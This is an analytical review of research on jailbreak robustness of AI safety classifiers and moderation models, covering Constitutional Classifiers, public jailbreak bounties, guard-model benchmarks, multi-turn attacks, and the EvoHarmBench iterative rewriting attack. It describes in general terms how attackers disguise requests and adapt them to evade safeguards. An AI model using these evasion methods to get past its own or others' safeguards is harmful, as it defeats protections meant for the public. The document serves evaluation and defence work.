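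The developers also vary the harmless examples and add harmless queries from contractors. More kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust, just as DARWIN-Guard improved when its attacker had more disguises.

To test a version of the classifiers trained on the chemical-weapons rules, the researchers set aside 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used kinds of variation absent from this step of training. Claude refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with the classifiers. This is some of the best evidence that training on varied attacks helps against unseen ones. However, the model that wrote extra training attacks may have been exposed to some of the held-out kinds. The researchers also used their collection of jailbreaks to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may have slightly inflated the results.

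### A bounty and a public demo

Sharma and colleagues also had people attack an earlier prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

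Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine contained such answers to more than six. The researchers believe many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the automated grading rather than in the classifiers. One report seemed completely successful, but only because a software fault had let users see text the classifier had flagged.

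The prototype was robust but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. The later version, trained on the chemical-weapons rules, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. The bounty participants never attacked that version.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking an online system built to block questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people tried. The 339 who got it to answer at least one of the eight test questions spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got answers to all eight, all of them in the last two days. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another had a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

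Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day of the test and paid four participants a total of $55,000. The prizes may have encouraged more effort, but participants also had more time to learn how the system behaved. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that thousands of people had failed to break the system.

The demo was in some ways easier to attack than a live service. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker might not be able to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas the operator of a live service could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix weaknesses as they appear.

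### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of the older design and three replacements. The older design judged the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply separately, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in light of the prompt. The first replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads them together. The second adds a smaller model that checks exchanges first and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

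The third design uses a probe for the first check instead of the smaller model. A probe reuses activations, the numbers that the chatbot calculates anyway while writing its reply. At each token t, it calculates a score

z_probe = w·ψ_t + b,

where ψ_t is the list of activations, and w and b are learned in training. For a chatbot with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier scores it too, and the final score is

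0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

Combining the scores works better than using either one alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk attack is one that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to older design | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
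|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final design would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

The same summary reports that refusals fell 87%, from the original 0.38% of traffic to 0.05%. However, the version of the older design in these tests refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop seems to have come from changes such as different training and thresholds, not from the new design.

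The improvement in robustness is less certain than the cost savings, because the tests found so few high-risk attacks. If the final design were as easy to break as the older one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If the final design were only as robust as the two-stage design without a probe, that chance would be 48%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although one person's attempts are often variations on the same idea. The designs also guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty between some tests.

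Cunningham and colleagues also tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose attempts were not in the classifiers' training data. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, which is encouraging for its use against new attackers. But the attackers had written these attacks against other systems and could not revise them after seeing the probe's decisions.

A successful jailbreak can make the chatbot less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two types of attack that had worked against the older design. The difference between the two suggests that attackers might find methods that reduce accuracy less.

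### What a failed attack proves

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−rT).

This chance is 5% when rT is about 3, so the test rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate higher than about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. Lower rates are still compatible with the result. One person working full-time would reach 580 hours in about 14 weeks, and an organised group could easily do that much work.

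The calculation also assumes that future attackers will be no more skilled or better equipped than the ones in the test, which may not be true. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without a probe, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Pay affects who takes part and how long they keep trying. Dinan and colleagues' workers earned points with no cash value. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty program that offered up to $25,000 to test classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes in October 2026 for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

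An attacker who can sell access to a jailbreak may have more reason to keep it secret than to report it for a bounty. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. The tool serves a different purpose from answering weapons questions, so it is not evidence that the classifiers for those questions failed.

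Anthropic now also runs a continuing bounty for universal jailbreaks of its live systems, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Unlike a one-week contest, this gives people time to respond to changes in the classifiers. A count of successful reports would be most informative alongside the number of people who tried and the hours they spent.

### Narrow rules

The constitutions in these tests cover a few kinds of weapon. Most people never ask about them, which makes it easier to keep the overall refusal rate low. The refusals may still burden scientists. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry or biology, and all the refusals fell on harmless conversations in that group, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% in those fields. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions.

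A social network's rules cover much more common subjects, such as insults, gambling and sex, and harmless posts on these subjects often resemble harmful ones. The hate speech experiment is closer to moderating a social network, and its last model still misclassified more than a quarter of the annotators' new entries. That model is far smaller and older than today's moderation models, so a current one might do much better. To test this, researchers would need attackers who know the platform's slang.

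## Tests by outsiders and by attackers that adapt

A developer that tests its own model chooses the attacks, the labels and the scoring rule. Outside researchers can test many models under the same rules, although their choices of prompts and labels also affect the results. The simplest of these tests use a fixed set of prompts.

### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

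The new set contains 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. More than half of the harmful prompts present the request as professional work, 47 as research and 28 as business. The rest fall into groups of ten, including emotional appeals, attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, and borderline requests. These are all familiar types of jailbreak, so the test mostly measures performance on new examples of known attacks.

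The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, a very different mix from the new set. A model that rarely flags anything will score much better on the public set than on the new one, even if it recognises harm equally well in both. The table therefore gives unsafe recall, calculated from Young's published figures. The results are ranges because Young does not report how each model did on the ten new harmless prompts.

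| Guard model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall hardly changed. Most of its apparent decline comes from the new set's smaller share of harmless prompts. The decline in the top three models is real and far larger than the set's margin of error of about 8 points.

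Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 may be a better choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell the least. But it missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones. A small drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model detects new attacks well, because random guessing would produce no drop at all. Young also found that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones from the same family, and suggests that the smaller ones may generalise better. For example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was more accurate than the 8-billion one. But it wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger model, so it may have been more accurate only because it flagged more prompts overall.

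The top models may have declined because their training data contained the public prompts or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. Some of those prompts had been online since 2022 or 2023. Young considers contamination a plausible explanation but says the experiment cannot prove it.

The new prompts are probably also harder. Many of the public ones openly ask for something harmful, such as malware, while the new ones often hide the aim behind a plausible job. A model could therefore do worse on the new ones even if it had never seen either set.

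Some of the labels are also debatable. One borderline prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another pleads for a refund after a shop's deadline. Young's error rates imply that a guard model should flag both kinds of prompt, but a developer whose safety policy covers weapons and hate speech might reasonably disagree. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the guard models' policies may not call for flagging the same prompts.

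A fairer test of contamination would use reworded versions of the public prompts, with each request equally explicit and its label unchanged. A large drop on the reworded prompts would point to memorisation. The 57-point drop Young measured is good evidence that scores on public prompts overstate how well Qwen3Guard-8B will do elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

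### Attacks that unfold over a conversation

Wang and colleagues put nine guardrails, including several guard models, in front of the chatbot Llama 3 8B and tried nine kinds of jailbreak. Six used prompts written in advance, and three adapted to the system under attack. The table gives percentage results for some of the guardrails. Two of the adaptive attacks are LLM-Fuzzer, which varies a single message, and X-Teaming, which uses several language models to plan and revise a whole conversation.

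| Guardrail | Attacks it let through, average | Attack success, average | LLM-Fuzzer success | X-Teaming success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7 | 49 | 91 |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 70.4 | 22.7 | 45 | 91 |
| WildGuard, checking prompts | 35.2 | 14.3 | 0 | 96 |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 28.0 | 13.5 | 1 | 92 |
| GuardReasoner, checking replies | 14.1 | 14.1 | 5 | 95 |
| Gradient Cuff | 26.9 | 14.8 | 36 | 64 |

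GuardReasoner and WildGuard stopped nearly all of the LLM-Fuzzer attacks but made no measurable difference to X-Teaming. Both attacks adapt, so adaptation alone does not explain why the guard models failed against X-Teaming. X-Teaming also spreads its request over several messages, and it used a stronger attacking model than LLM-Fuzzer did. ActorAttack, which uses conversations written in advance, succeeded 22.7% of the time with no guardrail and 10.7% with GuardReasoner checking the replies, so guard models can give some protection against attacks spread over several messages. That protection failed when the attacker could also revise the conversation, as X-Teaming does.

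Gradient Cuff, which examines how the chatbot's tendency to refuse changes with the prompt, resisted X-Teaming best. It also wrongly flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions, the highest rate among the guardrails on that test.

A low average attack success rate can make a guard model look useful even when the chatbot would have given few harmful answers without it. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, let through all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, but only 4.4% of them produced a harmful answer, the same share as with no guardrail.

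### Who did the refusing

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how many of a system's refusals come from its guard model. When the guard model blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed message and never consults the chatbot. The researchers could therefore count the guard model's blocks exactly, and they used a language model to identify the chatbot's own refusals. The guard model's share is

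blocks by the guard model / (blocks by the guard model + refusals by the chatbot).

They placed WildGuard in front of two chatbots that can read images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition.

| What WildGuard received | Blocks by WildGuard | Refusals by the chatbot | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The request disguised as code or formal logic | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
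| The original request, while the chatbot got the disguised one | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The condition in the last row cannot occur on a real service, because the operator never sees the original request behind a disguise. It can occur in an experiment if the testing program stores both versions and passes the original to the guard model by mistake. The mistake would make a guard model look almost immune to disguise, since attack success was 1% in that condition and 25–48% when WildGuard read what the attacker had sent. Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in the published code for one defence. They also found other code that could allow the same mistake, but no other published result that it had inflated.

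A guard model blocks some requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway, so even an accurate count of blocks overstates how much protection the guard adds. WildGuard blocked 28% to 30% of disguised requests, but adding it lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points.

Presenting requests as images is an extreme case of an unseen attack. WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly worded requests when they were given as text, but none when the same words were given as images. It accepts only text, so training it on disguised text would not help. A guard model that also processes images blocked 99 of the 100 in each format.

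### Twelve rounds of rewriting

In August 2026, Jian and colleagues, from the team that developed Yuvion, published EvoHarmBench, a benchmark that tests how moderation models cope with an attacker who keeps revising posts. It starts with 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation. Software sorts these into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings.

A language model rewrites every post in a cluster using a shared strategy. The moderation model under test judges each rewrite and gives its reasons. Another language model compares the rewrite with the original and rates how well the harmful meaning has survived. A third reads all of these results and proposes a better strategy. The program adopts the proposal only if it raises the cluster's score,

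(1/n) · Σ b·c,

where n is the number of posts, b is 1 if a rewrite gets through and 0 if it does not, and c is its meaning score from 0 to 1. The process runs for 12 rounds. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, plays all three of the attacker's roles.

The table shows the share of posts that each moderation model missed, first as collected and then after rewriting. A rewrite counts only if its meaning score is at least 0.5.

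| Moderation model | As collected | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Every post in the set had already got past a platform's filters, so the middle column does not show the models' miss rates on ordinary harmful posts. The fixed test still ranked the models fairly well, since the three that missed the fewest posts as collected were also the most robust after rewriting. But the test greatly understated how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

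It also did not reveal some of the weakest areas. In a cluster of posts promoting gambling platforms, the models caught every original post but missed 85.7% of the rewritten versions. In another, which directed readers to social media accounts, the miss rate rose from 0% to 94.2%. Of the five categories, pornography (91.7%) and gambling and fraud (89.8%) were the easiest for the attacker, and abuse (62.5%) was the hardest. An insult may be harder to disguise because its target must still recognise it, whereas an advert can succeed if only a few interested readers understand it.

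Most of the increase came in the early rounds, so an attacker may not need all 12, but a full run on an average cluster requires about 260 verdicts, each with written reasons. A platform's users usually learn only that a post has been blocked, and an operator can restrict accounts that keep trying. The benchmark's attacker therefore has more information than most real attackers.

### Practising on one model and attacking another

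Attackers can avoid an operator's limits by practising on a different model. To test this, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran them unchanged on the other two. The rewrites succeeded 72–77% of the time against the model they were developed against and 48.7–55.4% of the time against the others.

Roughly 40–50% of the increase in miss rate carried over when rewrites developed against one model were used on another. Across the six pairings, the transferred rewrites raised the miss rate by 14 to 21 points, compared with 36 to 41 points for rewrites aimed directly at the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed 36.2% of the posts as collected and 50.3% of the rewrites developed against GPT-5.5. The researchers describe the transferred rewrites as keeping 66–73% of the original success rate, which overstates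 the carryover because each model already missed about a third of the posts before any rewriting.

The rest was specific to the model under attack. An operator gains some protection by using a model that attackers cannot query freely, but not enough to rely on. The result also suggests that developers can train on rewrites that fooled another model, although rewrites made against their own model should reveal more of its weaknesses.

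### Ordinary fine-tuning

Jian and colleagues also tested whether standard SFT makes small models more robust. They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 expert-labelled posts from a real platform, half harmful and half harmless. The posts covered the same five categories as the benchmark. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, before and after training.

| Model | Overall | Pornography | Spam |
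|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2 → 89.1 | 98.6 → 79.0 | 83.6 → 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2 → 91.4 | 98.6 → 89.9 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6 → 92.5 | 97.7 → 96.4 | 72.3 → 84.4 |

The average fell only slightly, from 91.3% to 91.0%, but training made all three models harder to fool with disguised pornography and easier to fool with disguised spam.

This experiment tests whether a model trained on ordinary labelled posts learns enough about harm to recognise it when it is disguised. On this evidence, a few thousand such posts give almost no protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The experiment does not test training built around evasion, because the researchers did not select the 5,000 posts for their disguises, add rewrites that had fooled the models, or use reinforcement learning.

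Even as a test of ordinary SFT, it was fairly weak. The models learned to answer yes or no, whereas the benchmark's instructions ask for a reason followed by a 0 or a 1. The training was light, with three passes over the data at a low learning rate and updates to only a small set of added parameters. The attack was also so strong that a modest improvement might not show after 12 rounds. The researchers do not report results on the posts as collected, which would have shown whether the training had helped against a weaker attack.

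The most useful addition would be a third version of each model, trained on the same number of posts but with disguised harmful and harmless text among them. Comparing it with the version trained on ordinary posts would show what the disguised examples add. The team did not include Yuvion among the 13 models it tested, although Yuvion's report had appeared two months earlier.

### How much the result depends on the set-up

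The attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's language model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused to help or produced harmless text. Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, so Qwen3-32B barely improved on posting the text unchanged, and GPT-5.5 did much worse. Each replacement model also took over the rating of meaning, so the three figures come from different judges.

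The lower figures offer little reassurance, because real attackers can choose a model that complies. But they show that the 80.3% figure depends on the particular models and rules used in the test. A better attacking model could raise it, and one that is less capable or refuses more often could lower it considerably.

The moderation models' instructions also help the attacker. They warn against blocking too much and tell the model to pass a post when the evidence is insufficient. In the advertising category, they allow a vague invitation to get in touch if it gives no identifiable way to do so. Jian and colleagues point out that the same instructions applied to posts before and after rewriting, so leniency alone cannot explain the increase. Leniency could still explain part of it, because disguise makes the evidence less clear, and a rule to pass doubtful posts therefore helps a disguised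 post more than a plain one. The researchers did not repeat the test with stricter instructions.

Stricter instructions would make models wrongly flag more harmless posts, but the benchmark cannot measure this because it contains no harmless posts. Some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 may therefore reflect how readily each model flags doubtful posts rather than how well it decodes disguised ones.

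The meaning score is another weak point, because the language model that assigns it has both the original post and the rewrite, whereas a real reader has only the rewrite. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 3 on a five-point scale. For adverts with contact details, this means a person could recover the details only with considerable reasoning, so some of the "successful" adverts might reach very few customers.

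People checked 438 rewrites that had got past moderation. The automatic score matched their judgment of whether the harm had survived in only 60.7% of cases, while always answering "yes" would have matched it in 81.3%. People found the harm intact in 77.1% of the rewrites that scored less than 0.5 and 83.8% of those that scored higher, so the score hardly distinguishes rewrites that kept the harm from those that lost it.

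Jian and colleagues treat their success rate as a conservative lower bound because the score misses many rewrites that people still find harmful. But it may not be a lower bound, since the score also counts some rewrites that people find harmless. If the percentages from the human check hold for the seven leading models, high-scoring rewrites that people recognise as harmful would make up 67% of all rewrites (0.803 × 0.838). Low-scoring rewrites that got through could add at most 15 points, so the total would be between about 67% and 82%. Even 67% is far above the 38.4% miss rate for the posts as collected, so the weak score does not undermine the main finding.

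All of the posts are in Chinese, which has many ways to replace a character with one that looks or sounds similar. The same attack might work less well in English, or rely more on coded language, but nobody has run it in another language.

### Why Yuvion's scores are not comparable

Yuvion-32B's combined score of 20.6% and GPT-5.5's 73.1% come from different tests, so the lower score does not show that Yuvion is more robust. Qwen3-8B, the only model in both tests, scored 34.4% in *Yuvion LLM* but 91.2% in EvoHarmBench.

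The tests' different scoring rules cannot explain the gap on their own. If 91.2% of rewrites get through with a meaning score of at least 0.5 each, the combined score must be at least

0.912 × 0.5 = 45.6%.

Including blocked rewrites in the average could lower this minimum only to 41.6%, which is still above 34.4%. Unless the two tests rate meaning very differently, the newer attack must have been more effective against Qwen3-8B. Differences in the posts, the instructions to the moderation model, the attacking model and the number of rounds could all have contributed, but *Yuvion LLM* does not specify the attacking model or the number of rounds.

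The team could settle the matter by testing Yuvion and its Qwen3 starting models on the newer benchmark with the same attacker, and on harmless posts with similar disguises. In the nearest existing result, DARWIN's adaptive attacker had a 99.2% success rate against YuFeng-XGuard, a related guard model.
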